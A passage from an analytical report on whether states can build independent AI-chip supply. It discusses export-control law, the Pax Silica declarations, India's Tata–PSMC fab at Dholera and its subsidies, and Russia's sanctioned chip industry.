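This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the cut-off was partial. Tom's Hardware expected ASML's staff to have to leave too, but ChinaTalk reports that Dutch and Japanese companies may still service advanced Chinese fabs in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that gaps in the rules let foreign toolmakers, including American ones, keep shipping tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment to China. Chinese fabs therefore lost many of their American engineers but kept the people who maintained their lithography machines. The episode does suggest that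 a large industry with stockpiles and experienced staff can survive losing one country's service, but nobody has tested whether it could survive losing Dutch and Japanese service as well.

The controls may have slowed expansion more than they hurt existing lines. In 2026, TrendForce cited a figure of under 20,000 wafers for all of China's capacity at 7 nm and below, roughly what SemiAnalysis had estimated for SMIC alone in 2023. If both figures are right, capacity barely grew in more than two years, as one would expect if China could maintain imported tools but not replace them. Other estimates are up to three times as high, so this evidence is only suggestive.

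### How American law reaches a foreign fab

A fab that has the supplies and willing engineers it needs can still face legal limits on what it makes and for whom. American export law is the most far-reaching source of these limits. It covers American-made goods wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment derives from them.

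A chip made in a third country can fall under the rule even if it contains nothing American and the fab's owners have no American business. It is enough that the fab uses American tools, such as Lam's etching tools or KLA's inspection machines, and that the chip is of a type the rule lists. The version for advanced computing chips applies whatever their destination, but whether a shipment needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. Almost every modern fab uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced accelerators.

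The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised these controls on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept the worldwide scope and tightened a presumption that chip manufacturers must apply. Fabs and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. They can now rebut this presumption in fewer ways when the designer or its parent company comes from certain countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the purpose as "critical oversight" of those countries' companies when they use advanced fabs elsewhere.

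Older chips mostly escape these rules. BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Google's first TPU would score 736, less than half of 1,600, the lowest threshold BIS set in 2023. The presumption for manufacturers likewise applies to chips made at about 16 nm or finer. A 28 nm fab making TPU-like chips would thus have considerable freedom over its chips, although its tools and spare parts could still come with conditions.

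Such conditions usually concern end use. An exporter finds out who will use an item and how, and a licence may forbid other uses or a transfer to another company in the same country. A government that redirected a fab from car chips to military accelerators could breach its conditions without sending anything abroad. The November rule applies this approach to data centres. If an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre serving companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, it needs a licence once the total score exceeds 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. The requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

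The revision also restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to three groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS can add more countries, and it warned that states that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the US export-control system or bans on individual companies. BIS also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a tiered worldwide licensing plan that the government never enforced.

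Ownership may soon matter more. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule in 2025 that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, which could cover a fab in a neutral country with a large Chinese shareholder. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the rule until 10 January 2027.

### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls

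The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control exports of chipmaking equipment separately, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) points out. A fab may therefore need permission from all three. Since 2023 the Dutch government has required licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines from the European Union, and in 2024 it added models suited to a 28 nm fab. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Friendly buyers can generally expect approval, but each government can still refuse a licence for later machines.

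Taiwan's government can keep TSMC from taking its newest process abroad, because it reviews large foreign investments by Taiwanese chipmakers and treats processes at 14 nm and finer as key national technology. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a limit under which processes used abroad must be at least two generations behind the best one in Taiwan. A state that hosts a Taiwanese fab or licenses its technology is therefore likely to get an older process, however much it pays. The 28 nm process is not on the list of key technologies, so it is much easier to license.

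The coalition's members currently disagree about servicing tools in Chinese fabs. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to match American restrictions on China. It asks them to require licences for servicing any tool in listed Chinese fabs, and to refuse those licences. If allies have not aligned within 150 days, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the bill.

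The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and thought it might have to wait (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

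The bill targets China, so it would not directly affect a fab in India or the Gulf. But it shows any buyer that a government may try to stop the servicing of a machine years after its sale. Because the Dutch have resisted, a state in dispute only with Washington might keep its lithography service, but it would still need a fab that could run without American etching, deposition and inspection support.

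### Pax Silica

Several states with chip plans have moved closer to the United States through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, European Commission, 2026). ITIF counts 25 signatories by August. A further text on expanding access to AI has 35, which sometimes causes confusion about the size of the group.

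The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and consists of statements of belief and intent. Its signatories favour joint work on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The passage closest to export control recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, and the word "respective" leaves each government with its existing policies. The declaration contains no list of controlled goods, no duty to license exports, no inspections and no penalties. It also doesn't promise anyone a fab, a machine or a fixed number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it carries no licensing requirements. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the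 initiative but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

On 15 November 2026 ten members, including India, Qatar and the UAE, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes five working groups, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties by itself, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, and the members would have to decide on any such measures later.

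Signing Pax Silica or the San Francisco Declaration does not put a state inside the export-control coalition. The coalition's members matter because they make things that others need and restrict them under their own laws. The Netherlands had done this for years without being a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Singapore, a founder, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. One day later, BIS filed the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips for five additional countries, including Singapore. Qatar and the UAE gained no exemption either. The same rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, and both have long belonged to one of them.

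The declarations could still draw their signatories towards the coalition over time. If the working groups led India or the UAE to adopt matching export laws, that country would in effect become a member, and its fabs would have to apply the export limits that an independent supply must escape. A government that relies on American chips in the meantime also has more to lose by defying Washington. For now, though, signatories remain legally free to build their own supply and are as dependent on foreign tools as they were before signing.

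### Seizing a licensed fab

One could object that this overrates contracts and licences, since the fab is on the state's territory and the state has police. In a war or a severe crisis, the state could seize the fab, ignore the licence, order the local staff to keep working and send every wafer to its own projects. On this view, independence depends mostly on political will, and a licensed fab is a reserve that a determined government can use when it needs to.

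The objection is right that a foreign court can't stop a machine in Gujarat or Abu Dhabi. But a seizure would probably set off the cut-off described above, so the government would need the accelerator's design and masks ready on the first day to make chips before its supplies ran out. Suppose wafers take three months to pass through a 28 nm fab and the photoresist lasts nine. The government would then get about six months of output, or 37 million chips like Google's first TPU, which is half the yearly output calculated earlier for a full-size fab at a 70% yield.

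A real seizure would yield far less, because that figure assumes a fab at its full planned size, with no breakdowns and no loss of skilled foreign workers. It also assumes that the government had already bought the memory and servers for all those chips. Even a twentieth of the output would be 1.9 million chips, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s by bandwidth, and they would keep working for years after the fab had stopped. That could be useful to a government that wants to run models for its army and ministries. But a developer trying to keep up with the frontier would need new chips every year, from a fab that no longer had its suppliers' support.

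## India's factory built on licensed technology

India is building the clearest example of a licensed fab. Tata Electronics, which the Tata conglomerate founded in 2020, owns the fab in Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat. The government approved the project in February 2024 (Firoz, 2026, *India's chip push*). No Indian company had a modern manufacturing process of its own, so Tata licensed one from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC).

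### The plan for Dholera

The arrangement with PSMC gives Tata access to 28, 40, 55, 90 and 110 nm processes, according to ASML (2026). The fab will use 300 mm wafers and cost about $11 billion (910 billion rupees). Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training* puts the planned capacity at up to 50,000 wafers a month and lists the products as power-management chips, display drivers, microcontrollers and some logic for high-performance computing. Tata calls the plant "AI-enabled", which refers to automation inside the factory, not to making AI accelerators.

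The central government pays up to half the cost. The India Semiconductor Mission, which runs the subsidies, says in *Semicon India Programme (ISM 1.0)* that the support is "pari passu", meaning the government pays its share in step with the company. Half of the 91,000 crore cost is 45,500 crore, about 60% of the original budget of the programme that approved the fab.

ASML and Tata signed a memorandum of understanding on 16 May 2026. Under it, ASML will provide lithography tools, help train local staff and develop research facilities with Tata. The announcement gives no machine models, quantities or delivery dates, and such a memorandum usually comes before binding orders.

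Which machines Tata needs depends on the node. The tightest metal lines on a 28 nm chip are about 45 nm wide, compared with roughly 120 nm on a 90 nm chip. The best DUV machines without water under the lens have an NA of about 0.93, so by the Rayleigh criterion the finest lines they can print in one exposure are

0.25 × 193 / 0.93 ≈ 52 nm.

These "dry" machines are good enough for 90 nm chips, but the finest layers of a 28 nm chip need immersion machines. Tata's move from 90 nm to 28 nm will therefore probably need a Dutch export licence.

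Tata has sent more than 200 people to PSMC's plants in Taiwan for training and hired executives from Intel and the American contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries. A person familiar with the training called talent "the biggest gap". IO+ reports that the ASML agreement includes laboratories where Indian engineers will learn to maintain lithography machines as well as operate them. The maintenance training may be the most useful part of the deal for India's independence, because a fab cut off by its foreign suppliers loses their service engineers first.

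Tata announced more partners at the SEMICON India trade fair in September 2026. Business Today's *Tata Electronics partners with Japanese, Malaysian firms to boost semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) covers four of the agreements, and Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) gives a longer list from early December. Japan's Sumitomo Chemical will supply photoresist and high-purity chemicals and explore making them in Gujarat. Fujifilm, also Japanese, plans to invest about 700 crore rupees (less than $100 million) in a materials plant at Dholera. Malaysia's Kelington will install infrastructure in the fab, two Japanese companies will work on storing and transporting materials, and a Singaporean developer will build a 363-acre park for suppliers.

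Two of the new partners are potential customers. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, is preparing to make its MOSFETs (simple transistors that switch power) at Dholera, and the Indian design company L&T Semiconductor is considering making its chips there. Neither agreement mentions AI accelerators.

### A later start, on an older process

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, originally expected the first chip from the Dholera plant in December 2026. By July 2026 he expected commercial production in mid-2028, according to TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) reported that the plant would likely produce its first wafer in 2028.

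The original date of December 2026 was probably never realistic, since it was less than three years after approval. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, says in its roadmap *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026) that fabs typically take four to five years to begin production. Mid-2028 is a little over four years after approval, and Webindia123 describes construction as advanced. NITI Aayog adds that improving yield and testing reliability take several more quarters before chips reach the market, so large deliveries may not begin until 2029.

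In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the fab would start mainly at 90 nm. In *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) called this decades-old technology and a sign of how far India still has to go. Tata replied that it had always planned to start with 55 and 90 nm before introducing 28 nm, which would be "a key part of our offering". A PSMC spokesperson said technology transfers usually begin with the more mature processes.

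Tata's reply is plausible. A new workforce will learn faster on a process that tolerates more error, and ASML's announcement in May had already listed the older nodes. But Outlook Business points out that Tata's group chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had described 28 nm in an annual report as the starting point of the company's semiconductor journey. Tata's reply also gave no date for 28 nm.

Starting at 90 nm makes commercial sense for cars and industrial equipment, although those chips sell for less. Northeast Herald's *From AI to chips* cites Vaishnaw's estimate that nearly 75% of global chip demand is between 28 and 90 nm. The choice matters much more for AI because, by the earlier estimates, a wafer would provide only about a twentieth as much arithmetic at 90 nm as at 28 nm.

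### What Semicon 2.0 pays for

The Indian cabinet approved a second round of subsidies, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026. The budget rose from 76,000 crore rupees in the first programme of December 2021 to 127,500 crore (roughly $14–15 billion), and now covers chip design, equipment, materials, fabs, packaging, research and training (Goel 2026, *Semicon India 1.0 vs 2.0*).

For a new silicon fab, the India Semiconductor Mission will pay 40% of eligible capital costs, down from 50% of project costs in the first round. The fab must use 300 mm wafers, have capacity for at least 40,000 wafer starts a month and cost at least 20,000 crore rupees. The applicant's group must have had revenue of at least 7,500 crore rupees in one of the previous three years. It must also own or hold a licence for a production-grade process.

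The process requirement follows from experience. India has tried to attract fabs for two decades, but neither a 2005 proposal backed by the American chip company AMD nor incentive schemes in 2007 and 2012 produced a large commercial fab. Business Today's *Did customs delays sink India's 2005 AMD semiconductor project?* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying that the government had "learnt from past attempts". In 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn left a joint venture with the Indian company Vedanta, which had struggled to find a technology partner. Requiring a working process at the start screens out such projects.

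The same rule makes dependence on foreign technology likely. Nearly all companies that own a production-grade process are foreign, so if one of them applies, India gets a hosted fab. If an Indian company applies, it will almost certainly need a foreign licence, as Tata did. An Indian laboratory with a promising process it had never run in production would not qualify. India gets factories sooner this way, but foreign companies control the process for at least the first few years.

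The 40,000-wafer minimum also makes a small fab for strategic needs hard to fund. NITI Aayog recommends a single fab at 14 to 7 nm to meet national requirements, not to match foreign volumes. To qualify for the 40% subsidy, that fab would need capacity equal to twice China's total production at 7 nm and below, if the low estimate that TrendForce cited is right. Cost would also be a problem. NITI Aayog says a 3 nm fab costs more than $15 billion, and a 40% subsidy for one would use about two-fifths of the Semicon 2.0 budget.

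Before the cabinet's decision, KNN India reported that incentives for 3 nm and 2 nm were likely, but the fab rules set no minimum node, and a new 90 nm plant gets incentives at the same rate as a 3 nm one.

Other parts of Semicon 2.0 do more for independence. The India Semiconductor Mission will support research on chipmaking equipment, local production of materials, and the assembly of new or refurbished tools and their components. Refurbished tools are a sensible target because a country that can rebuild an old etching machine can probably keep its existing ones running. A separate category funds up to 75% of research projects, including work on advanced manufacturing processes, according to the India Semiconductor Mission. But funding has started slowly, at less than 1% of the total. The 2026–27 budget, which came before the cabinet's approval, set aside only 10 billion rupees for the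 new phase, as Construction World's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 Accelerates Domestic Chip Capacity* reports.

### Packaging plants already at work

Official statements that India already makes chips refer mostly to packaging. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists 12 approved projects from the first programme. Nine are packaging plants and only one, Dholera, is a silicon fab. The other two are a fab for silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics, and a plant for gallium nitride displays.

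The American memory maker Micron began commercial production in Gujarat on 28 February 2026, followed by the Indian companies Kaynes on 31 March and CG Power on 4 July, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies*. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026) reported that five of the 12 were in production by mid-September.

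A packaging plant receives finished wafers or dies, connects the dies to a base that fits on a circuit board, seals them and tests them. It doesn't print circuits. Micron's plant packages memory from the company's fabs abroad. It gives India jobs and useful experience but no memory supply of its own, because the plant would have no work if Micron stopped sending dies.

These plants are also not yet ready to package an accelerator. NITI Aayog recommends a national centre with pilot lines for joining several dies and HBM-class memory, which implies that India still has to develop this skill. The government now pays 35% of capital costs for advanced packaging and 25% for conventional plants, according to Vikaspedia. Since packaging is the easiest step for a latecomer to enter, these subsidies may be the best-spent part of the programme.

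### Indian designs and where they become chips

India is much stronger in chip design than in manufacturing. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many of them in the Indian offices of foreign companies. Vaishnaw says these engineers already help design 2 and 3 nm chips. But the designs belong to their employers, and designing a 3 nm chip teaches an engineer little about how to deposit or etch its layers.

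The best-known domestic project is SHAKTI, a family of processors that the Indian Institute of Technology Madras began in 2013. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands), so no foreign company can withdraw a licence for it. Gadgets 360 reported on an earlier SHAKTI chip made by the state-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali. The institute celebrated the chip as independence in design and manufacturing, but the laboratory uses a 180 nm process. If density is inversely proportional to the square of the number in the node's name, a 28 nm chip has about 41 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 180 nm one.

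In October 2025 the government announced a 7 nm SHAKTI processor for servers. The Press Information Bureau's *Powering Next-Generation Technology* (2025) describes uses in finance, communications and defence but names neither a fab nor a budget for the processor. No factory in India can make a 7 nm chip, so a foreign foundry would have to make it. The chip is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator, though it could be useful for AI as a host processor for accelerators. The Tribune calls another processor, DHRUV64, "Made-in-India", a phrase that Indian officials and newspapers often apply to chips that Indians designed, wherever they are made.

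EconoTimes' *Modi Cites 325-Plus Student Chip Designs* (2026) reports that by August 2026 students in one government programme had sent 254 finished designs for manufacture, 175 to the Mohali laboratory and 79 to foreign foundries. By March the laboratory had made and packaged 94 student chips. The government is modernising it to handle more of this work. The laboratory is useful for teaching people how a fab works, but it is poorly suited to making AI chips.

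The government also supports start-ups, giving 105 small companies access to professional design software and 24 of them a total of $83 million, or about $3.5 million each. NITI Aayog estimates that a state-of-the-art design company needs several hundred million dollars, or well under $100 million if it reuses designs for mature nodes. PMIndia lists drones, surveillance cameras, smart meters and "AI systems" among the products in development, but no data-centre accelerator. These products are a reasonable match for Dholera's processes, which suit small devices far better than training clusters.

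Semicon 2.0 aims to keep these designs under Indian control. The India Semiconductor Mission requires one category of supported design companies to keep their intellectual property and design files in India and to follow Indian rules on exports and foreign ownership. The state can also take equity in start-ups. Takshashila Institution's *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (2026) warns that the government will then own stakes in companies that it also selects for subsidies and regulates, and asks how the state will value those stakes and when it will sell them. These rules don't give India control over the software its designers use, most of which comes from American companies.

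### Official targets for 7 nm and finer

At Davos in January 2026, Vaishnaw set out a path from 28 nm to 7 nm by 2030 and 3 nm by 2032, with partners including IBM. A few days later he made clear that he meant factories as well as designs, saying "manufacturing, we should reach 3 nanometre" (India TV, 2026). Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0* reports a further target of 2 nm by 2035.

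In August, Outlook Business reported a looser timetable, with Vaishnaw aiming to reach 7 to 3 nm within eight years, or by 2034. EconoTimes still gave the dates as 2030 and 2032 in October, so it is unclear whether the government has changed its plan or the minister was speaking imprecisely.

None of the 12 approved projects is a 7 nm fab. The research scheme could fund work on a 7 nm process, but that would not provide a factory. If a fab takes four to five years to begin production, one that India approved in December 2026 would do so between late 2030 and late 2031. The 2030 target is already close to impossible unless a company can build unusually fast.

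Finding a process to license would be just as hard. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC are the main companies with experience of production at 7 nm or an equivalent node. Taiwan's government would have a say over a licence from TSMC, and a licence from SMIC would be politically very difficult for India. IBM develops advanced processes in its laboratories but gave up its chip factories in 2015, so its process might not count as production-grade under India's rules. For 3 nm, India would also need EUV machines from ASML.

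NITI Aayog's advice is much more cautious than the minister's targets. The agency says India should "pivot away from the catch-up game in the foundry race" and concentrate on packaging, design, power chips and mature nodes. It recommends two or three fabs at 28 to 65 nm, and lists a single 14–7 nm fab among measures that would take six to ten years. This plan fits the available money better than a race to 3 nm.

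### India and the five conditions

India does not produce AI chips yet. Its government's shared pool for AI research and start-ups had more than 45,000 graphics processors in June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, and foreign companies supplied them. If Dholera reached full size and used a tenth of its wafers for 28 nm AI chips, with a 40% yield, it would produce about 43,000 H100-equivalents a year by memory bandwidth. That is roughly the size of the government's pool if every processor in it were an H100. That output depends on a 28 nm line with no public start date, an accelerator design that nobody has announced for it, and a decision to turn paying customers away.

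A complete domestic supply chain is further off. India has no commercial DRAM fab, so even an accelerator that avoided HBM would need imported memory dies. Local plants could probably package a simple chip with ordinary memory. India would still need foreign servers and network equipment, although a home-designed host processor might eventually reduce that need.

India will depend on foreign suppliers for nearly all replacement parts and consumable materials. The Sumitomo and Fujifilm projects could help more than their size suggests, because photoresist spoils too soon to stockpile for a long cut-off, and a plant in Gujarat could keep making it. But both suppliers are Japanese, and a local plant would still need their recipes and probably some imported ingredients. India would be in a stronger position if its own companies learned to make photoresist and its engineers learned to service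 the lithography machines without ASML.

India has considerable legal freedom for a country with a licensed fab. It is outside the export-control coalition, its membership of Pax Silica does not oblige it to copy American rules, and a 28 nm chip like Google's first TPU falls below the American thresholds for advanced chips. Its weak point is the contract with PSMC, whose terms on customers, military use and termination are not public. Taiwan's government could also pressure PSMC in a crisis.

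The Dholera factory will be easy to observe because PSMC's engineers will know the process, ASML's will know the machines, and the government will have to track spending to pay its half. Outsiders may find it harder to track the chips after they leave the factory. NITI Aayog recommends separate secure fabs and packaging lines for defence, with isolated networks and a controlled supply chain. Such a plant would be harder for foreigners to monitor, but India has not announced one.

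Optimists have a good precedent in Taiwan. In 1976 its state research institute, ITRI, licensed a chip process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. TSMC grew out of ITRI a decade later. NITI Aayog wants India to set up a similar body to master processes and pass them on to Indian companies. Unlike Taiwan in the 1970s, India also has a very large pool of chip designers and a home market that NITI Aayog expects to exceed $200 billion a year by 2035. Its relations with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States are good enough for it to buy most of what it needs, and two rounds of subsidies suggest that the government is serious.

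The Mohali laboratory is a less encouraging precedent. It also got its 180 nm process from a foreign company, Israel's Tower, and still makes chips at 180 nm more than a decade later. It served state customers at low volume and had little pressure to improve, whereas Tata must compete for orders. But Tata's Dholera fab will enter a market where Chinese fabs already sell mature chips cheaply. If Tata loses money on 90 nm chips, it may be slow to pay for the immersion machines that 28 nm requires.

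The funding is also well short of what India's own planners want. NITI Aayog estimates that India needs $135–180 billion of investment over ten years, including $45–60 billion from the government. Semicon 2.0 supplies between a quarter and a third of the government's share. Even with full funding, NITI Aayog aims for domestic chips to meet only 35–50% of local demand by 2035, with most of the volume at mature nodes.

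Commercial success would not necessarily make Dholera more independent. Tata has strong reasons to keep working closely with PSMC, ASML and its Japanese suppliers, because their help raises yield and reassures customers. Learning to manage without them would cost money and might strain those relationships. The government would probably have to fund that work separately, and its subsidies for equipment, materials and process research are a small start. If those programmes go well, India could have a self-sustaining 28 nm fab in the 2030s, when 28 nm will be even further behind the best AI chips than it is now.

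## Russian chip production under sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the export-control coalition cut it off from most chips, tools and services. Unlike India, Russia has since been unable to buy lithography machines from ASML or send engineers to Taiwan for training. Its industry is therefore the best available evidence of how a national chip supply fares after foreign suppliers leave, although the industry was already small and old before the cut-off.

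### The fabs in Zelenograd

Most Russian chip production is in Zelenograd, a Moscow district that the Soviet government developed for electronics, and the leading manufacturer there is Mikron. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, cites the lithography specialist Denis Shamiryan, who says Mikron makes 180 nm chips in volume but 90 nm chips only in small numbers. Its 90 nm equipment came from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. In 2022 Mikron planned to spend 10 billion roubles, partly on used machines, to double its capacity for 180–90 nm chips to 6,000 wafers a month, according to ICT.Moscow (2022), which implies a capacity of about 3,000 at the time.

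The Insider also reports that Mikron makes up to 4 billion chips a year. If Mikron made them from 3,000 wafers a month, each 200 mm across, the average chip would be about 0.3 mm². Either most of the chips are very simple, like those in transport tickets, or the 4 billion figure is too high.

The neighbouring company Angstrem supplies the Defence Ministry and arms manufacturers from older lines. A related company, Angstrem-T, tried to build a more modern plant. Evertiq (2008) reported that Angstrem-T planned to fit out a 1991 building as a fab for 200 mm wafers, with machinery due by the end of 2009. The company bought used production lines from an AMD plant in Dresden and meant to make chips at 130 and 90 nm. It went bankrupt in 2019 without doing so, and NM-Tech took over the plant.

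One Russian fab, Crocus Nano Electronics, reached a finer node with a 65 nm process for a type of magnetic memory, but it could carry out only half of the production steps itself. Sanctions cut it off from the foreign companies that did the rest, and it went out of business.

*Microelectronics in Russia*, a 2022 study by Saakyan, Siraev and Shamilovsky for the consultancy Yakov & Partners, estimates that Russian fabs were making about 8,000 wafers a month (in 200 mm equivalents), all at 90 nm or coarser. The fabs had equipment for 26,000 a month, but the NM-Tech and Crocus plants were idle. The study forecast a capacity of roughly 129,000 a month by 2026. Nothing published since suggests that Russia came close, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports* (2026) still gives 90 nm as the country's limit. Russian fabs don't publish their yields, and the 85–95% yield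 cited in the 2022 study is a world benchmark.

If all 8,000 wafers carried 90 nm AI chips, with the 70% yield assumed earlier, Russia would make about 11,000 H100-equivalents a year, measured by raw operations. The chips alone would draw about 100 MW. Using all 26,000 wafers would raise output to about 35,000 H100-equivalents a year. Both output figures overstate what Russia could make, because Mikron's volume production is at 180 nm.

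### Old machines and imported parts

According to a Ukrainian report that The Insider cites, five ASML machines were working in Russia in 2022, at Mikron and three other organisations in the industry. The machines use light with wavelengths from 365 to 193 nm, and ASML describes them as 15 to 20 years old. The count seems to leave out the idle lines from Dresden.

ASML told The Insider that it had never sold much equipment to Russia. Importers have brought in about $50 million worth of ASML-branded goods since 2014, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. ASML says these were parts from old, dismantled machines. It also says it does not service the machines in Russia or control the second-hand market in parts.

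Russia imported $150.5 million worth of goods for making chips and circuit boards in 2023, according to customs data that The Insider obtained. Some of the buyers resell equipment or make solar panels, so the chip fabs received less than that. Tata's fab at Dholera will cost about 70 times the full $150.5 million. Almost $3.5 million worth of photomasks for ASML machines also passed through Russian customs that year.

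Materials are a further weakness. Saakyan and colleagues found that Russia had no mass production of 200 or 300 mm wafers and could not make gases pure enough for chips. Russian photoresist worked only at about 100–150 nm and coarser. Russian companies could make masks for 65 nm chips, but they used imported glass and equipment. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, still describes masks as an important vulnerability. The Insider found that Epiel, a Zelenograd company that prepares wafers for military chipmakers, imported $2.2 million worth of wafers in 2023, and that silicon from Taiwan was still reaching Russia's chip industry.

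Mikron and Angstrem have kept working for more than four years since the invasion. Angstrem has had trouble getting service for even longer, because of American sanctions in 2016. By contrast, some experts expect the most advanced foreign tools in China to fail within a year of losing service. The two cases are not fully comparable, because a 180 nm process tolerates much more drift in its machines and Russian imports of parts never stopped completely. Still, the Russian experience suggests that losing official service wouldn't quickly close a mature-node fab. However, Mikron's finest process is still the one it had in 2022.

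### Elbrus and Baikal without TSMC

Russia's best processors were made in Taiwan. The Moscow company MCST designs Elbrus processors on its own architecture, and Baikal Electronics designs processors on the architecture of the British company Arm. TSMC made almost all of them at 28 nm, according to Urusov (2023) in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*. Baikal had also prepared a server processor for TSMC's 16 nm process, but that processor never entered mass production.

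TSMC stopped deliveries to Russia almost immediately after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 MHz, have more than 144 pins or do arithmetic on numbers of 32 bits or more. Almost any desktop processor made since the early 1990s breaks at least one of those limits. The American foreign direct product rule closed off most other foundries. In March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC if it supplied Russia.

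Finding another willing foundry would not have solved the problem quickly. Urusov writes that moving a chip designed for TSMC to another manufacturer is only slightly easier than developing a new one. Baikal also lost access to new Arm licences when Britain sanctioned it in May 2022, although it kept its existing ones. MCST avoided this licensing problem because it owns the Elbrus architecture.

In November 2025 Baikal gave up trying to produce its Baikal-M processor in Russia. bne IntelliNews describes this as an experiment with a 65 nm process. But Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said there were not enough dies to assemble into chips, which sounds more like a trial of packaging existing dies. Either way, no Russian fab has replaced TSMC. MCST's deputy director for development, Konstantin Trushkin, hoped that suitable domestic fabs would appear between 2028 and 2030, according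 to *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*.

### What Russian companies use for AI

The largest publicly known AI supercomputers at the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex run on Nvidia chips from before the invasion. No Russian company is known to make a data-centre accelerator in volume. In December 2025 a deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, promised that a plan for developing Russian accelerators would be ready by July 2026. Producing a chip would take several years after that.

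Russian companies are looking to China, which has supplied over 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in recent years, according to a Kyiv School of Economics study cited by bne IntelliNews. In May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat, Russia's flagship language model, on Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). The most likely choice is Huawei's Ascend 950, according to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026). Sberbank would be competing for it with China's largest internet companies, including ByteDance, which had already ordered $5.6 billion worth of chips.

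Russian fabs have no process that could make a competitive AI accelerator, and this is a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Sberbank planned to invest 350 billion roubles (about $4.6 billion) in AI in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). www1.ru's *Supercomputer for 500 Billion Rubles to Appear in Russia* (2026) cites a report that the bank may spend at least that much on a single machine. Sberbank's AI budget for one year is larger than the federal budget for the whole electronics industry over three years, but hardly any of it could go to Russian fabs for accelerators because they lack such a process.

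### Targets and results

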